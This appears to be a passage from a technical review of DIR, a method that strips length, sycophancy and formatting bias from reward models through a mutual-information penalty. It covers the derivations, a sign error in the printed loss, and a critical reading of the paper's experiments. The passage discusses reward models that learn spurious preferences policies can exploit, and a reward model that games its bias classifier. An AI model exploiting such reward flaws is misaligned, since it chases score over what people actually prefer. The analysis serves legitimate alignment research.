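For a prompt $x$ with answers $y$ and $\bar y$, let $c$ be the preference between the two answers and $b$ the bias label. Li and colleagues want a reward model, with parameters $\phi$, that solves

$$\max_\phi\; I(c;\,x,y,\bar y) - \lambda\, I(c;\,b)$$

The first term keeps information about which answer is better. The second removes information about the bias, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. The idea comes from the information bottleneck, a technique for learning a compressed representation of an input that still predicts an output. An earlier method, InfoRM, applied the bottleneck to reward models without targeting a specific bias, whereas DIR removes information about a particular $b$.

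Calculating either term exactly would require the true probability distributions, which are unknown. During training, DIR therefore maximizes a lower bound on the first term and minimizes an upper bound on the second.

### The first term is the ordinary loss

One can write the first term as

$$I(c;\,x,y,\bar y) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(c \mid x,y,\bar y)\big]$$

where $H(c)$ is the entropy of the preference, the uncertainty about it before anyone has seen the answers. The true probability $p$ is unknown, but the reward model supplies a guess at it, $q_\phi = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big)$. No guess can have a higher average log-probability than the truth, so

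$$I(c;\,x,y,\bar y) \;\geq\; H(c) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\phi(c \mid x,y,\bar y)\big]$$

This is the Barber-Agakov bound. The entropy $H(c)$ depends only on the data, and the other term is the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed, so minimising that loss raises the bound. If the two answers come in random order, $H(c)$ is 0.69 nats. A reward model with an average loss of 0.50 extracts 0.19 nats about the preference from the answers, while one that can only guess has a loss of 0.69 and extracts nothing.

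This half of DIR is standard reward-model training, though the derivation makes it seem more novel. The information that the answers carry about the annotators' choices is fixed by the dataset, so training can bring the bound closer to that amount but can't increase the amount itself. Everything new in DIR is in the second half.

### The second term and the CLUB estimate

The reward model turns each prompt and answer into a hidden state $h$, the list of numbers in its last layer, and a linear head turns $h$ into the score. The predicted preference depends on the answers only through these hidden states. By the data processing inequality, a calculation can't add information about $b$ that its inputs lacked, so if the hidden states contain no information about which answer is longer, the prediction doesn't either.

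Li's group give the classifier the difference between the two hidden states,

$$\Delta h = h(x,y^w) - h(x,y^l)$$

Because the head is linear, the difference between the two scores depends only on $\Delta h$, so the inequality $I(c;b) \leq I(\Delta h;b)$ still holds. Using $\Delta h$ also halves the classifier's input size compared with concatenating the two states, and it produced slightly better reward models in the group's own comparison.

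The remaining step is an upper bound on $I(\Delta h;b)$. DIR takes it from Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, whose first author, Pengyu Cheng, is also an author of the DIR paper. CLUB stands for contrastive log-ratio upper bound:

$$I_{\mathrm{CLUB}} = \mathbb{E}_{p(\Delta h,\,b)}\big[\log p(b \mid \Delta h)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\Delta h)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(b)}\big[\log p(b \mid \Delta h)\big]$$

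The first average uses each pair's own label, and the second replaces it with a label drawn at random from the whole dataset. If $\Delta h$ contains no information about $b$, a pair's own label is no easier to predict than a random one, and the two averages are equal.

This is an upper bound because it equals the true mutual information plus the average over $b$ of $\log p(b) - \mathbb{E}_{p(\Delta h)}[\log p(b \mid \Delta h)]$. That average can't be negative, because $p(b)$ is the average of $p(b \mid \Delta h)$ over $\Delta h$, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms.

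The true $p(b \mid \Delta h)$ is also unknown. A two-layer classifier $q_\psi$ stands in for it, and the estimate on a batch of $B$ pairs is

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q_\psi(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q_\psi(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big]$$

For example, a batch might contain two pairs, the first with a longer chosen answer ($b=1$) and the second with a shorter one ($b=0$). Suppose the classifier gives $b=1$ a probability of 0.9 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second.

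| Pair | Actual label | Log-probability of actual label | Average over both labels in the batch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ln 0.9 = −0.105 | (ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) / 2 = −1.204 | 1.099 |
| 2 | 0 | ln 0.8 = −0.223 | (ln 0.2 + ln 0.8) / 2 = −0.916 | 0.693 |

The estimate is the average of the last column, about 0.90 nats. If the classifier gave the same probability for every pair, such as 0.5 when it can only guess, all the logarithms would be equal and the estimate would be 0.

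A yes/no label can share at most 0.69 nats of information with any variable, so the estimate of 0.90 must be higher than the true value. This is normal for an upper bound, but the estimate therefore doesn't measure how much bias remains. It also has no maximum, and would be 2.30 if the classifier in the example gave probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

### The training loop

Li's group considered having the classifier predict the number of tokens in each answer, but found an exact count very hard to recover from a compressed hidden state. They use a relative label instead. For length, $b$ is 1 if the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one and 0 otherwise. The same scheme works for any bias one can express as a category.

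The reward model and the classifier then take turns on each batch:

1. The reward model reads the prompts and both answers, and the difference between the hidden states gives $\Delta h$ for each pair.
2. The classifier trains for one or more steps to predict $b$ from $\Delta h$, by minimising the average of $-\log q_\psi(b \mid \Delta h)$. The reward model doesn't change during these steps.
3. The updated classifier provides the estimate $\hat I$ for the batch.
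4. The reward model takes one step to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss plus $\lambda \hat I$. The classifier doesn't change during this step.

The classifier has to adapt quickly because each update to the reward model changes the hidden states and can make the classifier's earlier predictions useless. Its learning rate in the experiments was 0.001, 500 times the reward model's initial rate. The reward model started from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, and each batch contained 128 pairs. Li's group set $\lambda$ to 1 in their main experiments. Training took 67 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 50 minutes for an ordinary reward model. After training, only the score is used, so a policy can train on this reward model as it would on any other.

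For several biases at once, DIR adds one penalty per bias, each with its own classifier and weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + \lambda_{\text{length}}\,\hat I_{\text{length}} + \lambda_{\text{syco}}\,\hat I_{\text{syco}}$$

The method depends on the chosen answer always coming first in $\Delta h$. The order affects the penalty, though not the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs. If the answers were in random order, a perfect reward model would favour the longer one 60% of the time. Its predictions would then carry 0.02 nats of information about which answer was longer, and the penalty would push it towards making mistakes. With the chosen answer first, a perfect reward model always favours the first answer, so its predictions carry no information about length.

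The reward model can therefore still prefer long answers when they are better. The penalty discourages a score gap that differs depending on whether the chosen answer was the longer or the shorter of the two. If $\Delta h$ carried no information about $b$, the reward model would be equally accurate in both cases.

Equal accuracy is a sensible target if the two kinds of pair are equally hard to judge. If annotators mostly picked the shorter answer when the two answers were close in quality, even an unbiased reward model would do worse on those pairs, and forcing it to be equally accurate on both kinds would reduce accuracy.

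### When the classifier is poor

Cheng and colleagues proved that CLUB is an upper bound when it uses the true $p(b \mid \Delta h)$. They say this is not automatically the case when a trained classifier replaces the true probabilities. The estimate is still an upper bound if the classifier's probabilities fit the real combinations of hidden states and labels at least as well as they fit random combinations. Otherwise, the estimate may be too low, but the error is small if the classifier is close to the truth. The appendix to the DIR paper presents the bound as holding for any classifier, though its proof covers only the true probabilities. The main text makes the weaker claim that a better classifier gives a more accurate estimate.

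A bad classifier can make a biased reward model look unbiased. If it outputs 0.5 for every pair, the estimate is 0, even if the hidden states reveal the length perfectly. If it is confidently wrong, the estimate can be negative. Swapping the two probabilities in the worked example gives $b=1$ a probability of 0.2 for the first pair and 0.9 for the second. The estimate is then −0.90, although the hidden states distinguish the two pairs just as well as before.

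This matters because the reward model is trained to lower the estimate. Between classifier updates, it can lower the estimate more by exploiting the classifier's errors than by removing the information. The next round of classifier training should correct that, so the alternation is essential.

In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) note that no estimator of mutual information can be good for every finite dataset, and that common ones struggle when the data have many dimensions. DIR's problem is easier than most because one of its two variables is binary, which reduces the task to classification. But the evidence for CLUB comes from quite different settings. Cheng's group tested its accuracy on simulated 20-dimensional data, where it had a lower mean squared error than the alternatives, and its use as a training penalty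 on images.

One could check this directly by freezing the finished reward model and training a new, larger classifier on its hidden states. If the classifier predicted $b$ better than chance on unseen pairs, the hidden states would still contain some information about $b$.

### Hidden states, yes/no labels and named biases

Removing $b$ from the hidden state is stricter than removing it from the score. If a reward model encoded length in its last layer and the head gave it no weight, its scores would be free of length bias, but DIR would still penalise it. The penalty can also discourage useful features that correlate with length. Answers with more worked steps are usually longer, so encoding the number of steps in the hidden state makes $b$ easier for the classifier to predict, and training puts some pressure on the reward model to drop that feature.

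*GUARD*, which addresses a different problem, applies the penalty to the score instead, using adversarial training to reduce the mutual information between reward scores and sensitive categories. The hidden states can then keep information about the category, as long as the score doesn't reveal it. Penalizing $\Delta h$ is stricter, but if the information is truly gone from $\Delta h$, no head can recover it.

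The yes/no label loses much of what made mutual information attractive. A pair of responses with 300 and 299 tokens gets the same label as a pair with 900 and 100, although a reward model that over-rewards length by 0.002 per token would favor the longer response by an extra 0.002 in the first pair and 1.6 in the second.

It can also hide a curved bias completely. The earlier reward model that gives medium answers a bonus of 1 is an example. If every combination of short, medium and long answers is equally common and annotators choose between them at random, the bonus helps the chosen answer in a third of pairs, hurts it in a third and makes no difference in the rest, whether the chosen answer is the longer or the shorter one. The score gap therefore has no mutual information with $b$, and DIR could leave in place the same bias that a linear correlation missed.

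Even with a yes/no label, mutual information can capture a dependence that correlation misses. Suppose the chosen answer leads by 1 point whenever it is longer. When it is shorter, it leads by 4 points half the time and trails by 2 the other half. The average lead is 1 point in both groups, so the lead's correlation with $b$ is 0, but accuracy is 100% in the first group and 50% in the second. The mutual information is 0.69 nats, the maximum. DIR can therefore detect differences between the two groups that don't show up in the average, but it can't measure how the bias changes with the size of the length difference.

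Rare features cause another problem with labels. If every pair in a batch has the same label, the estimate is exactly 0, whatever the classifier outputs. This almost never happens with length, but it can happen with bold type because most pairs have none in either answer. Zhang's group reordered their training data because of this problem. A yes/no label also fits poorly when neither answer has the feature. The classifier could treat these pairs as a third category, since CLUB isn't limited to two.

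Finally, DIR targets only the biases that developers have named in advance and labeled in every training pair. A program can label length and format. Sycophancy is harder to label, and Li's group avoided the difficulty by planting a fixed phrase of agreement whose position they knew.

### A minus sign in the printed loss

The loss given above for the reward model adds $\lambda \hat I$, so that training lowers the estimate. This follows from the objective, but it isn't what Li and colleagues print. They define the debiasing loss as $-\hat I$ and then add it to the Bradley-Terry loss, both in the main formula and in the algorithm:

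$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{printed}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + \lambda\,(-\hat I)$$

Taken literally, this reverses the method. In the worked batch, the printed debiasing loss is −0.90, and it would rise to 0 if the reward model removed all information about length. Training would therefore favor hidden states that reveal length more clearly.

The minus sign is probably a mistake in the write-up. The sentence after the definition describes the loss as an estimate of mutual information that training should minimise, which is true only without the minus sign. Cheng's group minimise $\hat I$ in their algorithm for reducing mutual information. The DIR paper also has sign problems elsewhere. It prints the classifier's loss once without a minus sign and once with it, and at one point proposes to "maximize" the Bradley-Terry loss. The correlation between reward and length also fell in the DIR experiments,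 when the printed loss should have raised it. Li's group have released their code, and anyone reproducing DIR should check the sign there before relying on the printed formula.

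## What the DIR experiments found on length, sycophancy and format

Li and colleagues tested DIR on length, sycophancy and format, but trained policies only in the length experiments. Their sycophancy and format results come from fixed-pair tests of the reward model. The weight of the debiasing penalty, λ, was 1 unless stated otherwise. The paper reports one number per result, with no repeated runs or confidence intervals, so a small lead over another method may be due to chance.

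### Length bias in the reward model

The length experiments used Skywork-Preference-80K-v0.2, a public preference dataset. Li's group compared DIR with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, Skywork's own public reward model, InfoRM, Shen's product of experts and Bu's ALBM. To measure length bias, they scored the answers in RM-Bench and correlated the scores with the answers' length in tokens. The table also gives RM-Bench accuracy, where "hard" means the wrong answer has the richer style and "easy" means the right answer does.

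| Reward model | Correlation with length | Hard | Normal | Easy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.533 | 42.8% | 72.3% | 89.2% | 68.1% |
| Skywork | 0.498 | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Product of experts | 0.516 | 44.9% | 73.2% | 88.9% | 69.0% |
| ALBM | 0.560 | see below | 71.5% | 90.3% | 67.4% |
| DIR, λ = 1 | 0.468 | about 45.5% | 73.6% | 88.9% | 69.4% |
| DIR, λ = 10 | 0.406 | 64.4% | 71.3% | 74.9% | 70.2% |

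The paper prints the same accuracy on the hard level, 47.88%, for ALBM and DIR at λ = 1. The total should be the average of the three difficulty levels, but 47.88% is inconsistent with the total in either row. Calculating the hard accuracy from the totals gives about 45.5% for DIR and 40 to 41% for ALBM.

At λ = 1, DIR had the lowest correlation between length and reward of the methods compared, but it was only slightly below the ordinary reward model's 0.533. Length accounts for about 28% of the variance in the ordinary model's scores and 22% in DIR's. Hard accuracy rose by roughly 3 points but stayed below chance, so the DIR model still usually scores a wrong answer in a richer style above a right one in a plainer style.

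The ordinary reward model gave longer answers higher scores, even though rejected answers in the Skywork training set are longer on average than chosen ones (707 tokens against 623, counting the prompt). Li and colleagues conclude that a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns "longer is better" even when the data do not favour length. The averages alone can't establish that, because a few very long rejected answers could raise the rejected average even if the longer answer was chosen in most pairs. As with ODIN, the correlation between length and score also pools answers to different prompts, so part of it may be unrelated to which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher.

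### What a heavier penalty does

Li's group trained reward models with seven settings of λ and compared them with the ordinary one, which corresponds to λ = 0.

| λ | RewardBench accuracy | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0% | 0.533 |
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 0.510 |
| 0.3 | 91.5% | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 92.1% | 0.480 |
| 1 | 92.0% | 0.468 |
| 2 | 91.2% | 0.440 |
| 5 | 89.5% | 0.415 |
| 10 | 87.0% | 0.406 |

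The DIR paper chooses λ = 1 as the best balance because RewardBench accuracy peaks near that value. Setting λ to 0.5 gives equal accuracy but does slightly worse on correlation.

Judged by RM-Bench, the penalty at λ = 10 removed most of the reward model's preference for the richer style. The gap between easy and hard accuracy shrank from 46 points to 10. Hard accuracy rose by almost 22 points and easy accuracy fell by 14, while normal accuracy, where both answers have the same style, fell by only 1. The correlation fell only to 0.406, which alone would suggest that the reward model kept most of its bias, but much of the remaining correlation probably comes from differences between prompts.

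The λ = 10 reward model, the only one here with a large reduction in bias, lost 4 points on RewardBench, which Li and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. All of their policy experiments used λ = 1, so it is unknown whether the λ = 10 model would train a better or worse policy.

### PPO with the length-debiased reward model

For PPO, Li's group trained for one pass over 20,000 prompts from Alpaca-GPT4, a set of everyday instructions. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed. They started from two policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already put through preference training, and OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT (the "SFT policy" below), which had only had supervised fine-tuning.

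They then ran nine benchmarks, five of which have not come up before. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, ProcessBench whether it can find the first error in a mathematical solution, and RACE whether it can answer reading-comprehension questions. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. Among the others, TriviaQA tests recall of facts. Scores are percentages, and the last row is recalculated from the others.

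| Benchmark | Llama-3.1: start | Skywork | DIR | SFT policy: start | Skywork | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.93 | 84.61 | 84.84 | 74.83 | 78.17 | 79.08 |
| HellaSwag | 77.21 | 76.42 | 77.33 | 72.51 | 74.76 | 74.52 |
| IFEval | 72.83 | 70.06 | 78.00 | 44.92 | 45.10 | 52.31 |
| MMLU | 72.31 | 72.33 | 72.64 | 54.45 | 52.40 | 54.30 |
| ProcessBench | 25.39 | 29.49 | 27.73 | 4.46 | 10.31 | 13.82 |
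| RACE | 66.50 | 53.89 | 62.02 | 79.21 | 78.82 | 80.32 |
| BBH | 64.52 | 65.69 | 67.27 | 61.20 | 62.68 | 62.99 |
| HumanEval | 70.12 | 68.29 | 70.12 | 60.98 | 57.32 | 63.41 |
| TriviaQA | 32.64 | 49.01 | 55.86 | 48.53 | 52.86 | 52.52 |
| Average | 62.83 | 63.31 | 66.20 | 55.68 | 56.94 | 59.25 |
| Average without TriviaQA | 66.60 | 65.10 | 67.49 | 56.57 | 57.45 | 60.09 |

DIR had the highest average on both policies. ALBM came second on Llama-3.1, at 63.92, and the product of experts came second on the SFT policy, at 57.85.

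Most of the gain on Llama-3.1 comes from TriviaQA, where its score rose by 23 points. Without TriviaQA, the gain falls from 3.37 points to 0.89, while the gain on the SFT policy hardly changes, from 3.57 to 3.52. PPO on everyday instructions is unlikely to have taught Llama-3.1 that many facts. It started 16 points below the weaker SFT policy on this test, and plain DPO without debiasing later raised its score to 55.12. More likely, the starting model phrased its answers in a way the scoring program didn't accept, and almost any further training fixed this.

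The gain on IFEval is the most convincing single result. DIR raised the score by 5.2 points on Llama-3.1 and 7.4 on the SFT policy, while the Skywork reward model lowered it or left it about the same. Some IFEval instructions limit the number of words, so a policy less prone to long responses might well score higher, though Li and colleagues don't break the score down by type of instruction.

Li's group trained an ordinary reward model on the Skywork data for the reward-model tests, but the PPO results lack the matching control, a policy trained with that model. The nearest substitute is the policy trained with Skywork's public reward model. The team that released the data trained that model with its own recipe, so a difference between this policy and the DIR policy may not come from the debiasing penalty.

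The length-penalty baseline gives some idea of how much a single run's results can vary. It subtracts 0.001 from the reward per token, so an answer 500 tokens longer loses half a point, on a scale where scores range over tens of points. On Llama-3.1, this policy lost 7 points on MMLU and 10 on HumanEval compared with the starting model, and gained 12 on RACE. The penalty seems too small to explain such large changes. On the SFT policy, its MMLU and HellaSwag scores equal the starting policy's to two decimal places, as if training had barely changed anything. If runs vary this much for reasons unrelated to length, a lead of 2 or 3 points in the average is weaker evidence of a real improvement than it appears.

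### Win rates and answer length

Li's group also compared the policies on ArenaHard, with Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, as judge. The table gives each policy's win rate against its own starting model and its average answer length in tokens. The last column gives the Llama-3.1 policy's win rate against what the paper calls GPT-4o-0314, presumably GPT-4-0314, ArenaHard's usual baseline.

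| Reward model | SFT policy: win rate | Length | Llama-3.1: win rate | Length | Against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | n/a | 416 | n/a | 754 | n/a |
| Skywork | 49.3% | 401 | 51.0% | 692 | 36.7% |
| Product of experts | 46.7% | 367 | 51.2% | 676 | 36.5% |
| ALBM | 49.7% | 430 | 51.9% | 722 | 37.7% |
| InfoRM | 40.2% | 352 | 51.7% | 691 | 33.7% |
| DIR | 51.9% | 360 | 54.3% | 679 | 41.9% |

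DIR won most often in all three comparisons. Its answers were among the shortest, so a judge's preference for long answers can't explain this result. Brevity alone can't explain it either, because InfoRM's answers on the SFT policy were even shorter and lost badly. The judge was told to value concise answers, though, which may have helped DIR a little against ALBM and Skywork.

With PPO against the Skywork reward model, answers got shorter too, by 62 tokens on Llama-3.1 and 15 on the SFT policy. The lengthening that Singhal's group found in 2023 did not occur here, so DIR had less to correct. Compared with Skywork, DIR shortened answers by a further 13 tokens on Llama-3.1 and 41 on the SFT policy. On Llama-3.1, the product of experts gave slightly shorter answers than DIR.

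ArenaHard has 500 prompts, so chance can move a win rate near 50% by 3 or 4 points. The 51.9% win rate on the SFT policy is compatible with no improvement over the starting model, and the 54.3% on Llama-3.1 is borderline.

The MT-Bench results point in the same direction but are even less precise. DIR's policies won 56.9% of comparisons with the starting model on Llama-3.1 and 56.3% on the SFT policy, while the best rivals won 51.9% and 53.8%. MT-Bench has 80 questions of two turns each, which gives 160 verdicts, so DIR's lead over ALBM on the SFT policy is only four verdicts.

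DIR has its clearest lead on length-controlled AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline. Its Llama-3.1 policy scored 19.7%, and the next best, trained with Skywork's reward model, scored 13.2%. Their raw win rates were much closer, at 31.3% and 29.4%. When training started from the SFT policy, DIR's length-controlled score was 5.5%, just ahead of ALBM's 5.1%, but Skywork had a higher raw win rate than DIR, 10.2% against 9.5%. The paper gives no AlpacaEval score for either starting policy, so these figures rank the reward models but don't show whether PPO improved the policies.

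DIR therefore came first in all seven judged comparisons, excluding the raw AlpacaEval rates. Together these results are better evidence than any single margin, but they aren't independent. The benchmarks all test the same two trained policies, so one lucky training run would affect several results.

Li and colleagues also cite the training curves, where DIR's policy reached the highest reward and made the smallest, steadiest updates. The rewards are hard to compare if each curve uses the scale of its own reward model, because a model that gives larger scores would produce a higher curve from the same answers. The paper's one full example is a question about how to log in to a server without a password. The judge preferred the DIR policy's answer to GPT-4o's, mainly because it recommended a newer type of key and turned off password logins. Those are improvements in content, but the example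 is only one selected case.

### DPO with the same penalty

DPO has no separate reward model to debias, so Li's group added the DIR penalty to the DPO loss. They trained both starting policies on about 10,900 preference pairs designed to make answers sound more human, and compared plain DPO, Park's length-regularised DPO and DPO with the DIR penalty. They again measured win rates against the starting model on ArenaHard.

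| Training | SFT policy: win rate | Length | Nine-test average | Llama-3.1: win rate | Length | Nine-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38.6% | 437 | 53.28 | 44.1% | 701 | 64.86 |
| Length-regularised DPO | 41.0% | 407 | 53.29 | 46.6% | 691 | 65.15 |
| DPO with DIR penalty | 45.3% | 405 | 56.34 | 49.1% | 685 | 65.95 |

Two of these averages differ from the printed ones. For DIR on the SFT policy, the paper prints 60.12, but the nine scores listed above it average 56.34. The gain over plain DPO is therefore 3.06 points, less than half of the 6.84 that the paper reports. For length-regularised DPO on Llama-3.1, the paper prints 65.04, but the scores average 65.15.

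Every win rate in the table is below 50%, so the judge preferred the starting models to all six trained policies. The dataset may be the cause, since ArenaHard does not reward sounding more human. Plain DPO also lowered the SFT policy's average from 55.68 to 53.28, with losses of around 6 points each on HellaSwag, MMLU and IFEval. With the DIR penalty, the average ended 0.7 points above the starting point, so the penalty mostly prevented losses in this experiment.

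On Llama-3.1, DIR's average lead over plain DPO across nine tests is 1.09 points. Most of it comes from HumanEval, where DIR solved 11 more of the 164 problems. The average lead on the other eight tests is 0.39 points.

### A planted phrase of agreement

To test sycophancy, Li's group planted a bias in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, by adding the words "Yes, you are right." to the start of one answer in some of the pairs. They varied the share of pairs that contained the phrase (20, 40 or 80%) and how often the phrase went to the chosen answer in those pairs (30, 50 or 70%).

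The 70% settings create a bias in favour of agreement, because the phrase is evidence that an answer is the chosen one. A reward model that learned this exactly would add $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ to the score of any answer that opens with the phrase. At 50%, the phrase carries no information. The 30% settings create a bias against agreement, and a reward model that learned it exactly would subtract 0.85.

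The test has two versions, one with clean pairs and one that adds the phrase to the rejected answer. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Pairs with phrase | Phrase in chosen answer | Clean: ordinary | InfoRM | DIR | Phrase added: ordinary | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 85.5 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 93.6 |
| 20% | 50% | 85.7 | 90.3 | 88.2 | 84.9 | 87.9 | 90.9 |
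| 20% | 70% | 85.2 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 83.1 | 86.6 | 85.1 |
| 40% | 30% | 86.0 | 88.1 | 87.4 | 88.9 | 90.3 | 93.9 |
| 40% | 50% | 87.0 | 87.7 | 89.8 | 84.8 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| 40% | 70% | 84.4 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 82.6 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
| 80% | 30% | 82.3 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 90.7 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| 80% | 50% | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 87.5 | 90.3 |
| 80% | 70% | 86.4 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 79.7 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

DIR is the most accurate in 13 of these 18 comparisons. InfoRM beats it in four comparisons on clean pairs and in one with the phrase added, at a 70% setting, where the phrase matters most. DIR leads in eight of the nine settings on the paper's overall score, which combines the two versions.

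The change in accuracy when the phrase is added is a better measure of debiasing than accuracy itself, because a reward model that ignored the phrase would score the same on both versions of the test. Averaged over the nine settings, adding the phrase shifted accuracy by 3.5 points for the ordinary reward model, 3.0 for DIR and only 1.7 for InfoRM, which doesn't target the phrase. DIR did worst where the phrase usually marked the rejected answer. With 40% of pairs contaminated, adding the phrase raised its accuracy by 6.5 points, so it had evidently learned to penalize the phrase.

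DIR does better in the settings that plant a real bias towards agreement. At 80% contamination, the phrase lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy by 6.7 points, InfoRM's by 2.4 and DIR's by 1.0. At 40%, DIR lost no accuracy, but the ordinary reward model lost only 1.8 points. At 20%, DIR lost 2.4 points, slightly more than the ordinary reward model's 2.1.

DIR also beat the ordinary reward model on clean pairs in eight of nine settings, sometimes by 4 points or more. These pairs don't contain the phrase, so insensitivity to it can't directly explain the improvement. The penalty may have reduced overfitting in general, which would also explain why InfoRM improved on the same pairs.

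The fixed phrase is a doubtful measure of real sycophancy. Li's group added it whether or not the user had claimed anything, so the reward model never had to compare a claim with the facts. Real sycophancy can run through a whole answer, as when an assistant praises a weak poem or persuasively defends a misconception. A reward model could ignore the phrase and still favour such answers. The test also used the same words as the training data, so it doesn't show whether the correction covers even a close variant such as "You're absolutely right". Li and colleagues didn't run SycophancyEval or train a policy on any of these reward models.

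### Bold type and lists

The format experiment reused the data recipe from Zhang's group, with planted pairs that favour bold type (0.7%) and lists (1.4%). The first two numeric columns show how often each reward model preferred the formatted version of an answer, where 50% is neutral. The other columns give accuracy on RewardBench, excluding pairs in which only one answer is formatted.

| Reward model | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
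|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Zhang's two-head method | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 80.1% | 89.6% | 92.2% |

DIR removed the measured preference for both formats about as well as Zhang's method did, and the differences are far too small to rank the two. The penalty worked surprisingly well on bold type, given that planted pairs made up only 0.7% of the data, or less than one pair per batch of 128 on average. Zhang's method needed the data to be reordered, but Li's group don't mention doing this.

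The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the reward models being compared started from different base models. Compared with the ordinary reward model, DIR gained 8.7 points on hard chat, 6.5 on safety and 7.1 on reasoning, and lost 5.3 on chat. Li and colleagues almost certainly copied the results for the other methods from Zhang's paper instead of rerunning them, since every figure matches to the last decimal. Zhang's group built their reward models on Llama-3-8B-it, while DIR started from the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Li and colleagues present the gains as better generalisation, but the newer model could account for much of them. Li's paper doesn't include a run that trains the same Llama-3.1 reward model on the same data with λ = 0, which would show how much of the gain came from DIR.

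The different starting model matters less for the preference figures, because an ordinary Llama-3.1 reward model would very probably have learned the planted bias too. No policy was trained here either, so it is unknown whether DIR would have stopped the growing use of bold type that Zhang's group saw under PPO and iterative DPO.

### Two penalties at once

Real preference data contain several biases at once, so Li's group also trained reward models with both a length penalty and a sycophancy penalty. They planted the phrase in 40% or 80% of HelpSteer3 pairs, placing it in the chosen answer 70% of the time. The last two columns show the results of repeating the phrase test.

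| Phrase in pairs | Penalties | RM-Bench hard | Easy | Total | Length correlation | Clean pairs | Phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | 39.9% | 89.0% | 67.3% | 0.481 | 84.4% | 82.6% |
| 40% | Length | 44.3% | 88.7% | 68.4% | 0.424 | n/a | n/a |
| 40% | Sycophancy | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| 40% | Both | 46.9% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 0.445 | 86.4% | 84.4% |
| 80% | None | 37.6% | 88.8% | 65.8% | 0.467 | 86.4% | 79.7% |
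| 80% | Length | 44.8% | 87.7% | 68.5% | 0.408 | n/a | n/a |
| 80% | Sycophancy | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| 80% | Both | 45.2% | 88.5% | 68.9% | 0.424 | 86.6% | 85.1% |

Compared with the ordinary reward model, the one with both penalties gave scores that correlated less with length and was more accurate on both versions of the phrase test. It also had the best RM-Bench totals. At 40% contamination, however, adding the phrase still lowered its accuracy by 2.0 points, against 1.8 for the ordinary model. Each penalty also weakened the other's effect. At the same contamination level, the sycophancy penalty alone raised accuracy on the phrase test by 6.0 points, but the two penalties together raised it by only 1.8. The length penalty alone reduced the length correlation by 0.057, while both together reduced it by 0.036. The penalties interfered less at 80% contamination, where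 adding the length penalty reduced the gain on the phrase test from 6.5 points to 5.4.

Li and colleagues call this a controlled trade-off and say that the joint model still "substantially" beats the ordinary one on sycophancy. That word fits the result at 80% but is too strong for the one at 40%. The table has no phrase test result for the length-only model and no length correlation for the sycophancy-only one, so readers can't tell whether removing one bias made the other worse.

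### Which kinds of generalisation the results support

For sycophancy and format, there is evidence that DIR works on new pairs like those in training, which is the easiest kind of success. The planted phrase and the planted formatting were the same in training and testing, and DIR mostly improved accuracy on pairs with the phrase and neutralised the formatting. For length, the paper does not report accuracy on held-back Skywork pairs.

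On preference data from other sources, the length-debiased reward model improved slightly, by 1.0 point on RewardBench and 1.25 on RM-Bench. The RM-Bench gain, from 68.1% for the ordinary reward model to 69.4%, may not replicate. In a comparison of two inputs for the bias classifier, Li and colleagues report RM-Bench scores that average 69.1% for what appears to be the same debiased model. An independent, unreviewed reproduction by SilverStRock, *DIR-Llama3.1-8B-RM*, used the same base model and dataset and scored about 68.5%. If the reproduction is closer to a typical run, the gain is only about 0.4 points. The reproduction's score comes from an evaluation during training, so the settings may not match the paper's exactly.

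The evidence for the third kind, a policy that does better on tasks absent from its RL prompts, comes entirely from the length experiments. The PPO prompts are everyday instructions, but the SFT policy improved on mathematics, code and detecting errors in proofs. Excluding TriviaQA, gains in instruction-following and reasoning on Llama-3.1 outweighed a 4.5-point loss in reading comprehension.

DIR beat the Skywork reward model by similar margins on both policies, 2.4 points on Llama-3.1 and 2.6 on the SFT policy when TriviaQA is left out. The two policies had received different amounts of preference training, so the similar margins are some evidence that the gain carries over to other starting policies. But both policies and the reward model are 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. Malik's group found that PPO often fails when the reward model and the policy come from different branches of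 a model family, and DIR has not been tested in that setting.

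## Causal training methods and tests on changed data

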